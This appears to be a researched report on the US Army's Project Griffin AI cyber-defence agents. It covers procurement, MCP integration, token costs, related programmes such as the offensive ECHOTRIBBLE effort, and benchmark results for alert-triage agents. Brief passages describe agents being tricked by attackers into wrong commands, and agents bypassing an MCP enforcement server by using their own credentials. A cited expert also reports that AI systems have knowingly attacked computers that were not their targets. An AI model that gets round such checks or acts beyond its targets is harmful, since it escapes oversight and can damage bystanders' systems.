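IRON must operate under a zero trust model, which assumes that an attacker is already inside the network. When Defender receives a command to isolate a laptop, it should check which agent sent the command and whether that agent has permission to isolate that laptop, even if the command comes from another Army computer. An intruder who gets into another machine then can't simply pretend to be IRON.

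These checks establish who is making a request and what they are allowed to do, but not whether the request is sensible. If an agent with permission to isolate laptops wrongly concludes that one is infected, perhaps because an attacker tricked it, zero trust lets the command through. Narrow permissions still limit the damage, because an agent that may isolate only laptops can't shut down a server.

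The solicitation also calls for open API standards, which any vendor's product can follow. This is important because the Army has a mixture of networks and old systems. With open interfaces, it could replace Tychon with another product, or one vendor's agent with another's, without rebuilding IRON. Engineers would still have to test each pairing, because tools may interpret the same command differently. One may respond to "isolate" by blocking all traffic, while another may leave email working. Some of the oldest systems may have no suitable interface.

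### What WWT and AWS have said about the design

WWT plans to connect agents and security tools through APIs and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Harper reported, but it has said little else about how the system will work. The commercial product of its partner, Crogl, gives a better idea of what the prototype might do, although WWT may be adapting that product heavily for the Army.

Crogl is a start-up with $30 million in funding, according to MSSP Alert's *Crogl offers MSSPs a free version of its agentic AI-powered security platform*. Its software sorts alerts, investigates them and documents the results. In AWS Marketplace's *Crogl*, the company describes an investigation much like the laptop example. The software looks up the computer and its user, traces which program started which, checks the sign-in records, searches older data and reads any relevant warning about current threats.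 It records every search and result in the customer's ticketing system.

Intellyx's *Rethinking SecOps with Crogl* (2025) explains that Crogl connects these facts by combining language models with a knowledge graph, a map of how pieces of data relate to each other. One tool might identify the sergeant's laptop by its serial number and another by its network address. If the graph records that both refer to the same machine, an agent can combine the two tools' data. According to Intellyx's *Rethinking SecOps with Crogl's Autonomous Investigations*, the graph works out the layout of each tool's data automatically, so customers don't have to convert everything into one format first. That would suit the Army's mix of systems. Intellyx is an industry analyst firm, and its articles are favourable to the product.

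IRON's specification calls for the system to send defensive commands automatically, but in the marketplace listing, Crogl's software investigates and then "The analyst makes the call." Either WWT is extending the product to send commands itself, or another part of the system, possibly from AWS, will issue them.

The listing also claims that an unnamed defence organisation uses Crogl on 60,000 alerts a month, and that this is equivalent to having six full-time analysts. That is 10,000 alerts a month per analyst, or about one a minute during working hours, which is too fast for anyone to do the investigation described above. Perhaps most of the alerts were trivial, or perhaps the organisation's analysts had never examined most of them. The listing gives no error rate, so the claim is evidence that the software can handle a large volume of alerts, but not that it reaches the right conclusions.

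#### How the Model Context Protocol works

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Introducing the Cortex MCP Server*. Without it, an engineer who wants an agent to use a security tool usually writes code for that tool's API. With MCP, a small program called a server sits between the agent and the tool. It gives the agent a list of available operations, with a description of each and the information it requires. The agent's language model picks an operation from the list, such as finding every computer that contacted a certain address. The server then sends the request through the tool's ordinary API and returns the answer.

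MCP saves more integration work as the number of products grows. Connecting five different agents directly to 20 tools could take 100 separate pieces of code. With MCP, it takes 20 servers and five agents that can use the protocol. Someone still has to update a server when its tool changes, so Palo Alto Networks' *Orchestrating the Agentic SOC* goes too far in claiming that this approach "eliminates integration maintenance". The company sells such servers.

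An MCP server can also be a convenient place to enforce rules, as Splunk argues, since every request from an agent passes through it. The Army could use it to log requests, refuse those that an agent isn't allowed to make, or hold some until a person approves them. But this works only if the agents can't reach the tools any other way, since an agent with its own password for the firewall, for example, could bypass the server.

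*Model Context Protocol for Agentic SecOps*, a personal project by markolauren, shows how a design might separate investigating from acting. One set of MCP tools lets an agent search Microsoft's security data, and another gives it access to Defender's response functions. An administrator could give an agent the search tools for months before adding the response tools. The project has no apparent link to Griffin, but it involves one of the two enforcement points that the solicitation names.

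AWS has not disclosed a design, and the Army's October statements don't describe one. AWS could be providing computing power, language models, a complete set of its own agents, or all of these. Crogl's software already runs on AWS's servers and works with whichever language model the customer chooses, so the two companies' contributions could easily be used together. However, AWS Marketplace carries thousands of other companies' products, and Crogl's listing there does not mention Griffin.

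## How were the two companies chosen, and what does $2.6 million buy?

The Army picked AWS and WWT in a quick, open competition, in which it asked companies which of their existing products could do the job. The competition drew more than 100 submissions, a lot for a pilot worth $2.6 million. Companies were probably attracted largely by the chance of a far larger contract, which could follow a successful pilot without another competition.

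### An open call instead of a detailed tender

In a conventional tender, an agency lists detailed requirements, companies bid, and the agency scores the bids against those requirements. For new military technology, the Army often paid a company its costs plus a fee to develop a system from scratch. Such systems could take years to reach soldiers and didn't always suit them when they arrived, according to Nesaw (2025), in *CPE-IEW&S Kicks Off First CSO Solicitation Focused on Electromagnetic Warfare*, an article by the office now buying Griffin.

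Griffin followed a different route, which had three layers. The Army Open Solicitation is a standing invitation to industry from the contracting command at Aberdeen Proving Ground. It covers everything the Army does and stays open until the Army cancels it, according to *ARMY OPEN SOLICITATION (AOS)*, a page on the government contract tracking site HigherGov. The August notice for IRON was a Call for Solutions, which is a specific request under that invitation with its own deadline. The commercial solutions opening (CSO) is the legal procedure the Army used for the call.

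In a CSO, the buyer publishes a problem and companies answer with a short paper. The buyer invites the most promising companies to present or demonstrate their products, then chooses a partner. The two sides only then settle the scope of work, timetable, deliverables and terms. Kim Nugent, who heads contract planning at the buying office, told Nesaw that the Army gives industry a problem, loose requirements and a basic budget, and asks "what do you have already built that fits this need?"

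This suits AI agents, which change so fast that a detailed specification could be obsolete before the system is built. But proposals are harder to compare when one company offers a complete set of agents and another offers a way to connect agents to existing tools. Because the scope is set last, the August solicitation shows what the Army asked for but not necessarily what AWS and WWT agreed to deliver.

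### Could the pilot lead to a bigger contract?

The legal basis of the competition was fairly clearly section 3458 of title 10 of the US Code, the law behind the CSO procedure. AFCEA and Breaking Defense both described the competition as a CSO, and HigherGov lists section 3458 among the laws available under the Army Open Solicitation.

The type of contract is less clear. A CSO can lead to a contract for commercial products under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing, or to an other transaction agreement, a more flexible deal to which the FAR does not apply. WWT calls its work a "prototype", which suggests the second, since the military often uses these agreements for prototypes, but a company might use the word loosely. Colonel Bergmann mentioned only "flexible procurement methods".

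Federal spending records may eventually settle this. The Pentagon withholds award details for up to 90 days for security reasons, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2*. If the Army signed the Griffin deals in the week it announced them, the details may not appear until late January 2027.

The type of agreement matters because a successful prototype may lead to a production contract. In August the same contracting command issued another call under the Army Open Solicitation, for modernising the systems that control power, water and machinery on Army bases. That call, Army Contracting Command's *Enterprise-wide OT/ICS/FRCS Modernization and Integration Prototype 1.0*, says the production contract may follow "without the use of further competitive procedures". The production contract could be much larger than the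 prototype agreement, and other parts of the military might be able to use it. An official must first confirm in writing that the prototype met the agreed targets, although the Army can move a useful part into production before the rest is finished.

The Army Open Solicitation generally allows follow-on production without a new competition, according to the summaries in Sweetspot's *ARMY OPEN SOLICITATION (AOS)*, another contract-tracking page, though Griffin's own terms may differ. If Griffin uses other transaction agreements for prototypes, the Army could probably move to production without a new competition. If it uses ordinary contracts, the Army would need to have included options for more work, hold a new competition, or justify going without one.

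Skipping the second competition saves time and gives companies a reason to do good work for little money. It also weakens the Army's position when negotiating the price, because by then the winner's software may be connected to dozens of Army tools. The call for base control systems guards against this by requiring government purpose rights over newly written code and interfaces, so the Army can give both to another company for government work. If Griffin's agreements contain the same clause, the Army could keep the connections that WWT builds and replace the agents.

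### From more than 100 submissions to two

Companies had a week to write their briefs, about a third of the time allowed by the call for base control systems. Pugh had said he didn't want Griffin's call to be "open for months", AFCEA reported. The base control systems call ran on a 40-day schedule because its funding was about to expire at the end of the government's financial year on 30 September. It is unknown whether Griffin's funding had the same deadline.

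A one-week deadline favours companies that already have a suitable product and people who write military proposals for a living, though it is less of a burden if the brief is short. Under the Army Open Solicitation's general procedure for proposals, a brief may have no more than five pages or fifteen slides, according to Sweetspot. The Army assesses it on technical merit, schedule, affordability and the company's viability. Selected companies then give a live pitch, and the Army may invite the best to submit a full proposal. Griffin also had three phases, and the first two were briefs and pitches, so the third was presumably a full proposal.

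Pugh said in October that the Army had narrowed more than 100 submissions to ten companies and then to two, Lawrence reported. Fewer than 100 companies may have competed, because the general procedure lets a company submit more than one proposal.

In the solicitation, the Army reserved the right to limit pitches to seven companies, DefenseScoop reported, but it did not have to use that right. It may have heard pitches from all ten companies, or it may have picked ten on paper and heard seven or fewer of them. Pugh's brief account fits either version.

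Forty-six days after the deadline for briefs, Pugh announced that the Army had chosen the companies. In that time officials had to read the briefs, hear pitches and consider proposals. That was enough time to judge whether a product looked useful, but not to run ten companies' agents on Army data for long, so most of the testing will have to happen during the pilot.

### Two very different suppliers

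AWS was already one of the US military's main cloud providers. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). The four companies can receive orders worth up to $9 billion in total under it.

The Army is a large AWS customer. In June 2024 it gave AWS a $114.5 million contract to continue providing computing and storage for 32 existing applications and customers, according to GovConWire (2024). The service is at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security level for cloud systems that hold secret information. A $158 million Army cloud contract followed in November and runs until September 2028. GovConWire (2024) reported that the Army received only one bid for it. The Missile Defense Agency also received only one bid for a $397.6 million cloud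 order it placed with AWS.

Griffin therefore attracted far more competition than some cloud orders many times its size. Very few companies can compete for those orders, and moving existing applications to a new provider is expensive. A follow-on to Griffin could face the same limits on competition.

WWT, by contrast, sells, installs and connects other companies' technology. Linenberger's remark about the Air Force is the only account of its comparable military work. He didn't name the projects or describe their results, so outsiders can't yet learn much from them about how well the Army's version will work.

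### AWS and the April exercise

It is reasonable to ask whether AWS's presence at the April exercise was fair to other companies. Its executives heard officials describe the Army's problem four months before the solicitation, which could have been an advantage when every company had a week to write its response. Soon after the exercise, Breaking Defense reported that the Army planned to buy some of the tools suggested there, with money it had set aside beforehand, and test them in two cyber defence units.

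Attending the exercise did not guarantee work, however. Most of the other companies that attended didn't win a Griffin award, and the Army opened the competition to all rather than buying directly from the participants. The exercise also dealt with the problem in general terms.

US procurement rules encourage officials to consult industry before they write a solicitation. The rules on organisational conflicts of interest apply when a company helps to write the requirements and then competes to meet them, or when it has inside information that its rivals lack. AWS would have had a conflict if it had drafted part of IRON's specification, but there is no public report that it did. Taking part in a half-day seminar with 13 other companies is a much weaker connection.

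The call for base control systems requires every company to check for such conflicts, disclose any it finds, and propose how to manage them. Griffin's call may well have had a similar requirement, because the same command issued both. The Army could also have reduced AWS's head start by publishing the exercise's scenario and questions with the solicitation.

Losing companies can sometimes challenge an award at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal contracts. G2 Ops did this when AWS and Microsoft received orders without a competition to move US Navy systems to the cloud. The GAO rejected its arguments, and AWS kept an order worth $76 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026). If Griffin uses other transaction agreements, rivals have less protection, because the GAO would normally review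 only whether the Army was entitled to use that kind of agreement, not its choice of companies.

### What the money can pay for

According to the award notice, *Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud computing capabilities*, the Pentagon gave AWS $7.2 million in 2024 for a trial of zero trust security, with an initial period and three optional one-year extensions. Griffin's two companies together will receive just over a third of that. Griffin is also worth less than 2% of AWS's $158 million Army contract, but that contract is less comparable because it pays for several years of cloud services rather than a pilot.

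If an engineer costs a contractor $300,000 a year, including overheads, spending all of the $2.6 million on staff would pay for fewer than nine engineers for a year. That could be enough to connect existing agents to a few security tools and try them on part of the network. It would cover only a small part of building IRON from scratch or running it across the whole Army. The companies might also spend some of their own money in the hope of winning a larger contract.

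Even with permission to skip a competition, the Army would still need to find money to continue the work after a successful pilot. Pugh told Breaking Defense in August that AI for cyber now needs "dedicated funding", because ARCYBER can't pay for this work from its operating budget alone. He expected AI to be a priority in the Army's cyber budget for at least the next financial year. He added that some of the money might come from outside the Army, since the military's branches often share such systems. He was talking about AI for cyber throughout the Army, of which Griffin is a small part, and the article gives no figure.

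### How token costs add up

The largest running cost may be the language model. Suppose IRON receives 100,000 alerts a day and an agent uses 20,000 tokens on each. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 English words. The agent would then use 2 billion tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, that costs $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. A trial on 1,000 alerts a day would cost $7,300 a year, so a product could look cheap in a pilot and its cost at full volume could later alarm Wayne Sok.

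Real prices vary by model, and suppliers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. At the end of 2025, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, and a fifth as much for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If an agent reads 18,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each alert, a year of use would cost about $5.1 million with Opus, nearly twice the cost of the entire pilot, and about $1 million with Haiku. Prices change quickly, so these figures are only a guide to what the Army might pay now.

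Agents can also multiply the bill because each time one uses a tool, its model usually has to process the whole record of the investigation again. Suppose an investigation takes ten steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and 20,000 at the tenth. That adds up to 110,000 tokens for a record that is only 20,000 tokens long. At $1 per million tokens, the yearly bill rises from $730,000 to about $4 million.

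Suppliers often give a discount on text that a model has just processed. If the repeated 90,000 tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill falls to about $1.1 million. An engineer can cut it further by having the agent stop as soon as the answer is clear, or by giving it only the relevant lines of a log.

Filtering makes an even bigger difference. The table again uses the simple case of 20,000 tokens per alert and one price for all tokens. The prices are invented for the example.

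| How IRON handles 100,000 alerts a day | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A model at $1 per million tokens investigates every alert | $2,000 | $730,000 |
| A stronger model at $5 investigates every alert | $10,000 | $3,650,000 |
| Fixed rules dismiss 90%, and the stronger model investigates the rest | $1,000 | $365,000 |
| A small model at $0.10 reads 2,000 tokens of every alert and passes 5% to the stronger model | $520 | $189,800 |

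In the last row, the small model costs $20 a day and cuts spending on the stronger model by $9,500 a day. But if 100 of the day's alerts come from real attacks and the small model forwards 98 of them, the stronger model never sees the other two. The Army would have to decide whether the savings are worth the missed alerts.

The Army also can't fully control the number of alerts. An attack that sets off ten times the usual number could raise the bill tenfold, to $20,000 a day in the first row. A strict spending limit would prevent that, but the agents would then stop investigating during the attack.

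The contract determines who pays for such surprises. The Army Open Solicitation allows fixed-price and cost-based awards, according to Sweetspot. With a fixed annual price, a supplier whose agents use too many tokens loses money and has a reason to fix them. If the Army pays for whatever the agents use, a supplier that also sells the computing power earns more from wasteful agents. Companies responding to the call for base control systems are asked to estimate the total cost over five years, including recurring costs. A similar estimate for Griffin would at least show what full use might cost before the Army commits to it.

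Even so, tokens may not be the largest expense. In the first row of the table, each alert costs two cents in tokens. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10. If the agents referred 1% of alerts to analysts, those 1,000 checks would cost $10,000 a day, five times as much as the tokens. Paying for a better model could then save money overall if it left fewer alerts for people to check.

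## What other cyber agents is the Army building?

ARDS includes two efforts besides Griffin, and ARCYBER has a small team that builds its own agents. The Army's chief information officer plans to use AI to check companies' software before it reaches the Army's network. ARCYBER is also developing agents to attack adversaries' systems.

ARCYBER's analysts already have simpler AI tools. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes two that work with the data in Gabriel Nimbus. NimbusAI flags likely threats for analysts, and GuardianGPT lets them ask questions in ordinary English. A soldier still decides what to do about each threat. Most of the newer efforts would have software do some of the next steps as well.

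### Panoptic Junction and deception

Panoptic Junction, an ARCYBER tool for detecting threats, is older than ARDS. It was due to start a 12-month pilot with US Cyber Command in late 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*. Its main purpose is to find unusual or malicious activity, including "living off the land", in which intruders use programs already on a computer instead of bringing malware. This leaves no malicious file for antivirus software to find, and each command may look like an administrator's normal work. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group publicly identified in May 2023, is the best-known user of this technique.

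The tool works in two stages. The first combines reports about current threats with the Pentagon's records of approved IT systems to work out which risks matter most for a particular part of the network. The second searches that part's event logs for signs of those risks. For example, if the records list an old remote-access server of a kind that hackers have recently attacked, the second stage might check sign-ins to that server especially closely.

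Barrett, who was still ARCYBER's commander, said the prototype detected malicious traffic effectively, and that anything it missed was either an unsuccessful attack or arguably benign. That is encouraging, but a failed attack is still worth detecting because the attacker may try again. ARCYBER also wanted to reduce false positives during the pilot, so the prototype probably produced too many. No detailed results from the pilot appear to have come out since.

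Pugh told the Augusta conference in August that under ARDS, the Army wants Panoptic Junction to act on what it finds and to use "agentic deception agents". AFCEA reported that Al Mollenkopf, science advisor to ARCYBER's commander, is responsible for it. Pugh didn't explain what kind of deception he meant, but Breaking Defense notes that the security company Acalvio uses the term for AI that tricks attackers with false information.

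Defenders have long used deception. They might set up a server that looks valuable but has no real use, or leave a false password in a file and wait for someone to try it. Honest users have little reason to touch either, so alerts from them are unusually reliable. If intruders tried a decoy password once a year, and curious staff or maintenance programs also set it off once a year, half of its alerts would be real attacks, compared with 3% of the laptop alerts in the earlier example. A good decoy also wastes the intruder's time.

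Ordinary decoys become less convincing over time. A file server that nobody has used for eight months doesn't look like part of a busy headquarters. An agent could keep adding plausible documents and sign-ins, or build a new decoy around whatever the intruder seems to be looking for. But someone has to make sure that soldiers never mistake the false information for real, since a supply officer could act on a fake delivery schedule meant for an intruder.

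### Purple teams

The third ARDS effort uses agents to assess the security of the Army's network and its vendors. Pugh calls these agents "purple teams", a term that combines red teams, the authorised attackers, with blue teams, the defenders.

In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders work together throughout, whereas in a conventional test the red team often works in secret and gives the defenders a report at the end. The attackers might sign in to a file server with a stolen password, then ask the defenders whether any sensor raised an alert. If none did, the defenders change their detection rules and the attackers try again. An agent could repeat that test every night or after every software update, while a human team might manage it once or twice a year.

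Testing vendors is harder because the Army can't break into a supplier's network without its consent. Breaking Defense describes this part as an audit, which might only involve checking documents and whatever is visible from the internet. The Army has not said publicly which office runs the effort, what the agents may do on a live network, or when they will start. In August, Pugh said only that the three ARDS efforts were "at varying stages".

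### Task Force Lexington

ARCYBER set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build its own agents. Members of the command had visited technology experts on the West Coast and concluded that the best approach was to have a small group work only on agents. In August the group had eight to ten civilians and service members, led by a lieutenant colonel, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Other parts of the command can ask it for anything from help with routine reports to agents that search for intruders.

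The task force gives each agent a job that already exists in the Army's cyber workforce. The first roles included software developer, data engineer, host analyst (who looks for signs of intrusion on individual computers) and exploitation analyst (whose job is usually to find ways into an adversary's systems). By August, ARCYBER also had a red team of agents and 17 "agentic mission elements". Some of its agents were searching the military's network every day.

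In October, Eubank said the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support. These teams normally consist of people who defend important military systems. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes one that practised protecting the infrastructure behind troop movements, supplies and medical care. Lawrence reported that Eubank said the task force had built the agents and was training them. Eubank didn't say that a complete team of agents was defending the live network.

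An agent starts with a job qualification record for its role, and the task force trains it to the same standard as a person, Eubank said in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. The agent then practises in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't affect real systems. It works on the Army's network only after this practice, with a person watching. If it makes a mistake, the staff teach it the right way and retrain it. ARCYBER intends to loosen the agents' limits over time, but in October Eubank said people still supervised all of their work.

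Treating agents like recruits makes it clear what each one is for, but the comparison can mislead. A person who handles ten test cases well will probably handle a slightly different eleventh, but a language model may not. If several agents use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, which is less likely in a team of people. Retraining can introduce new mistakes, so the task force would need to repeat the old tests each time. It is unclear whether "retraining" changes the model or only its instructions.

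Eubank claimed that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). That would make the agent about 90 times faster. But Ceder doesn't identify the task or give an error rate, and the agent would save much less time if an officer then needed a month to check its results.

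The task force has chosen not to use commercial frontier models, the most capable models that the leading AI companies sell, though companies still support its work. Eubank said the choice was partly because of token costs and the lack of AI governance, and that without governance "we're going to price ourselves out of business". The Army therefore has at least one way to use agents without paying for the most expensive models, though the models it uses instead may be less capable.

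### Project Gatekeeper

Project Gatekeeper is for software that companies want to sell to the Army. Before a program can run on an Army network, it usually needs an authority to operate (ATO), an official approval that can take months. Some Army organisations won't talk to a vendor that doesn't have one. Gatekeeper is supposed to let a company without a contract submit its code to an isolated environment and learn within minutes whether the code is secure enough, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*.

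Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, runs Project Gatekeeper, which was due to start on 23 October. Officials presented it as a way to vet code with AI, but the AI models were not yet in place four weeks later. *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026) reported that Chiulli expected to add them "next quarter", meaning early 2027. In the first phase, the Army plans to work with OpenAI to decide what the models should check, possibly using OpenAI tools such as Daybreak. Chiulli wants to avoid spending tokens on checks that ordinary scanners already do well. The Army will probably open the project to other model providers later.

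He also wants companies to use their own accounts with the AI providers. The companies would pay for the scans, but only they could see the logs, which might reveal weaknesses in their code. In November the system was open only to vendors with a Defense Department access card, and officials were still working on wider access.

Gatekeeper does not appear to be part of ARDS. It isn't one of the three efforts Pugh listed in August, it belongs to a different office, and neither DefenseScoop report connects the two. Gatekeeper and the purple-team effort both concern vendors, but Gatekeeper checks a particular piece of software, while the purple teams are meant to assess how secure the vendor is. A company's software could pass Gatekeeper's check even if hackers could get into the company's network.

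Gatekeeper would be of limited use for vetting Griffin's own agents. A scan can find a flaw in the code that connects an agent to a firewall, but it can't show whether the agent will recognise that an overnight software update is harmless.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

Unlike Project Griffin, ARCYBER's ECHOTRIBBLE is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to a document that ARCYBER gave to potential contractors. Biddle (2026) obtained this and other contractor documents for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. They describe agents that would move through computer systems on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or completely.

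ARCYBER's technology centre runs the programme with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which held an event for interested organisations in June. The event's web page calls for a tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight". *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies submitted 65 papers, five gave presentations in October, and officials chose one bid on 8 October without naming the company. AWS attended the June event, but that doesn't show it submitted a bid.

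Slides from the event list the prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. That date looks unrealistic because the chosen company still had no contract in mid-October, and six months of work from then would run until at least April 2027.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that it is "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI systems a mandate to neutralise threats. He pointed out that AI systems have already knowingly attacked computers that were not their intended targets. Krueger also founded Evitable, which wants a moratorium on AI development, so he opposes much more than this programme. But his objection is relevant to any agent that works on networks its operators don't control, where a mistake could harm a hospital or company outside the conflict.

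Army officials argue more generally that adversaries already use AI agents against the United States, and that the technology is too powerful to ignore. That is a reason to develop such agents, but it doesn't explain how the Army would confine them to their targets. ARCYBER did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's article.

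### Where Griffin overlaps with the other efforts

| Effort | Purpose | Responsible office | Latest known status | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Griffin (ARDS) | Judge alerts and respond to attacks | Project Manager Cyber Warfare buys it; ARCYBER will run it | Companies named in October 2026 | Specification includes isolating computers, blocking traffic and patching |
| Panoptic Junction (ARDS) | Detect threats, and later act and deceive intruders | ARCYBER's science advisor | Detection tool exists; extension planned | Future powers not public |
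| Purple-team agents (ARDS) | Assess the Army's network and vendors | Not public | Not public | Assessment; limits not public |
| Task Force Lexington | Build agents for cyber jobs | ARCYBER | Some agents on the live network | Work under human supervision |
| Project Gatekeeper | Vet vendors' software | Chief information officer | Open to some vendors; AI models due in early 2027 | Check code and clear it for a secure Army system |
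| ECHOTRIBBLE | Mainly attack adversaries' systems | ARCYBER's technology centre, with an innovation centre | One bid chosen in October 2026 | Disabling targets planned; rules for use not public |

Griffin overlaps most with Panoptic Junction. Once Panoptic Junction can act, both systems will detect and respond to threats on the Army's network. They could work well together if Panoptic Junction sent its findings to IRON and let IRON respond, but the Army hasn't said whether it plans this. If they act separately, they could interfere with each other. Suppose a deception agent is keeping an intruder busy with a decoy while analysts find out which other computers the intruder controls. If IRON then isolates the laptop the intruder is using, the intruder will know someone has noticed and may switch to a computer the analysts haven't found.

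Lexington's host and network analysts also do much of the investigating that IRON will need. This overlap could be useful during the pilot, because Griffin starts from commercial products while Lexington builds its own agents. The Army could give both the same alerts and compare their mistakes and costs. Otherwise it may pay for two sets of agents that do the same job.

The purple-team agents could help with that comparison. In a staged attack, the Army knows which alerts are real, so it can count how many each system wrongly dismisses. Ordinary operations don't give a reliable count, because nobody may ever discover the attacks that both systems missed.

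## How well can AI agents detect attacks and respond to them?

No test results from Project Griffin appear to be public as of early December 2026, so the best evidence comes from tests of other agents on similar work. In those tests, agents judged alerts well when they were given the relevant evidence, but often missed attacks when they had to find the evidence themselves. They could trace much of what an intruder had done to a computer, but were weakest at deciding how to respond.

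Many of these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the exact scores may already be too low.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks make up a tiny share of what happens on a network, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a network records 1,000,000 events in a day, 100 of them attacks, and a detector catches 99% of the attacks but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. That gives 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Analysts would need 1,683 hours to check them all at ten minutes each.

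This is the base-rate problem. If b is the share of events that are attacks, h is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Here b is only 0.0001, so the false alarms swamp the real ones unless f is tiny too.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
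|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

If 100 out of a million events were attacks, catching all of them instead of 99% would add one real alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false ones. A vendor's claim to detect 99% of attacks therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulated company with 200 staff, modelled on what Google has published about its systems. Simple rules for spotting known bad behaviour found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they found none. A method that combined weak signals from connected people, devices and services found 71% within the same limit, without using a language model. IRON's performance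 may depend as much on the filter in front of its agents as on the agents themselves.

### Sorting alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the task closest to IRON's. The team, from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. An agent started with one alert, searched the surrounding logs, and either dismissed the alert or passed it to an analyst. All the agents in the main comparison ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

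The team compared five common ways of organising an agent. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The best was also the simplest, making at most three searches before answering. Having an agent review its own work made its decisions worse. In one design, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30.3% when at least one did. But an empty result may only mean that the agent looked at the wrong hour or the wrong computer.

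Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion, and a third decides. AIDA may dismiss an alert only after searching thoroughly or finding evidence that the activity was harmless. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on 12 false alarms.

Much of the improvement seems to come from how the investigating agent searches, rather than from the debate between agents. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts and raised five false alarms. The full system also caught 50 and raised only one false alarm, but used more than five times as many tokens. The full system cost about 11 cents an alert, which would be $4 million a year for the 100,000 alerts a day in the earlier cost example.

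The test also covers a narrow range of attacks. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a website, which are noisy and usually happen before a break-in. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts for an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable error rate, but they are closer to what the Army most needs to catch. In a second recording, with a wider range of attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

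Agents do much better when they don't have to search for the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false positives and most of the real attacks among 135 alerts. Tsegai and colleagues point out that each alert in that test came with a recording of the relevant network traffic. IRON's agents will have to work out which of the Army's many logs to search.

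#### What the scores mean when attacks are rare

Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' main test, but less than 1% in the invented network above. With the same error rates, AIDA would pass on 96 of the 99 real alerts and about 117 of the 9,999 false ones. Only 45% of the alerts that reached analysts would be real, compared with 95% in the test. AIDA would still help greatly by cutting the analysts' work from 1,683 hours to about 36.

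Canale's results are less encouraging, even with newer models. Google's Gemini 4 and a smaller Gemini model removed about 90% of the false alarms. But of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, Gemini 4 dismissed every alert for 12, and the smaller model for 17. In the invented network, an agent that dismissed real alarms at Gemini 4's rate would lose about 31 of the 99, and the remaining 68 would still be mixed in with 1,000 false ones.

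Canale got better results by restricting what the model could dismiss. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Gemini 4 judged the rest and could dismiss an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90%. With these restrictions and better detectors, the whole system found 61% of the attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on its judgement. When Canale repeated the test in three new simulations, Gemini 4 missed four of 23 such attacks.

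#### A trial with professional analysts

In practice, analysts will work alongside the agents, which may change the analysts' own judgement. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes how Microsoft tested this with its own product, an agent that sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and a third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

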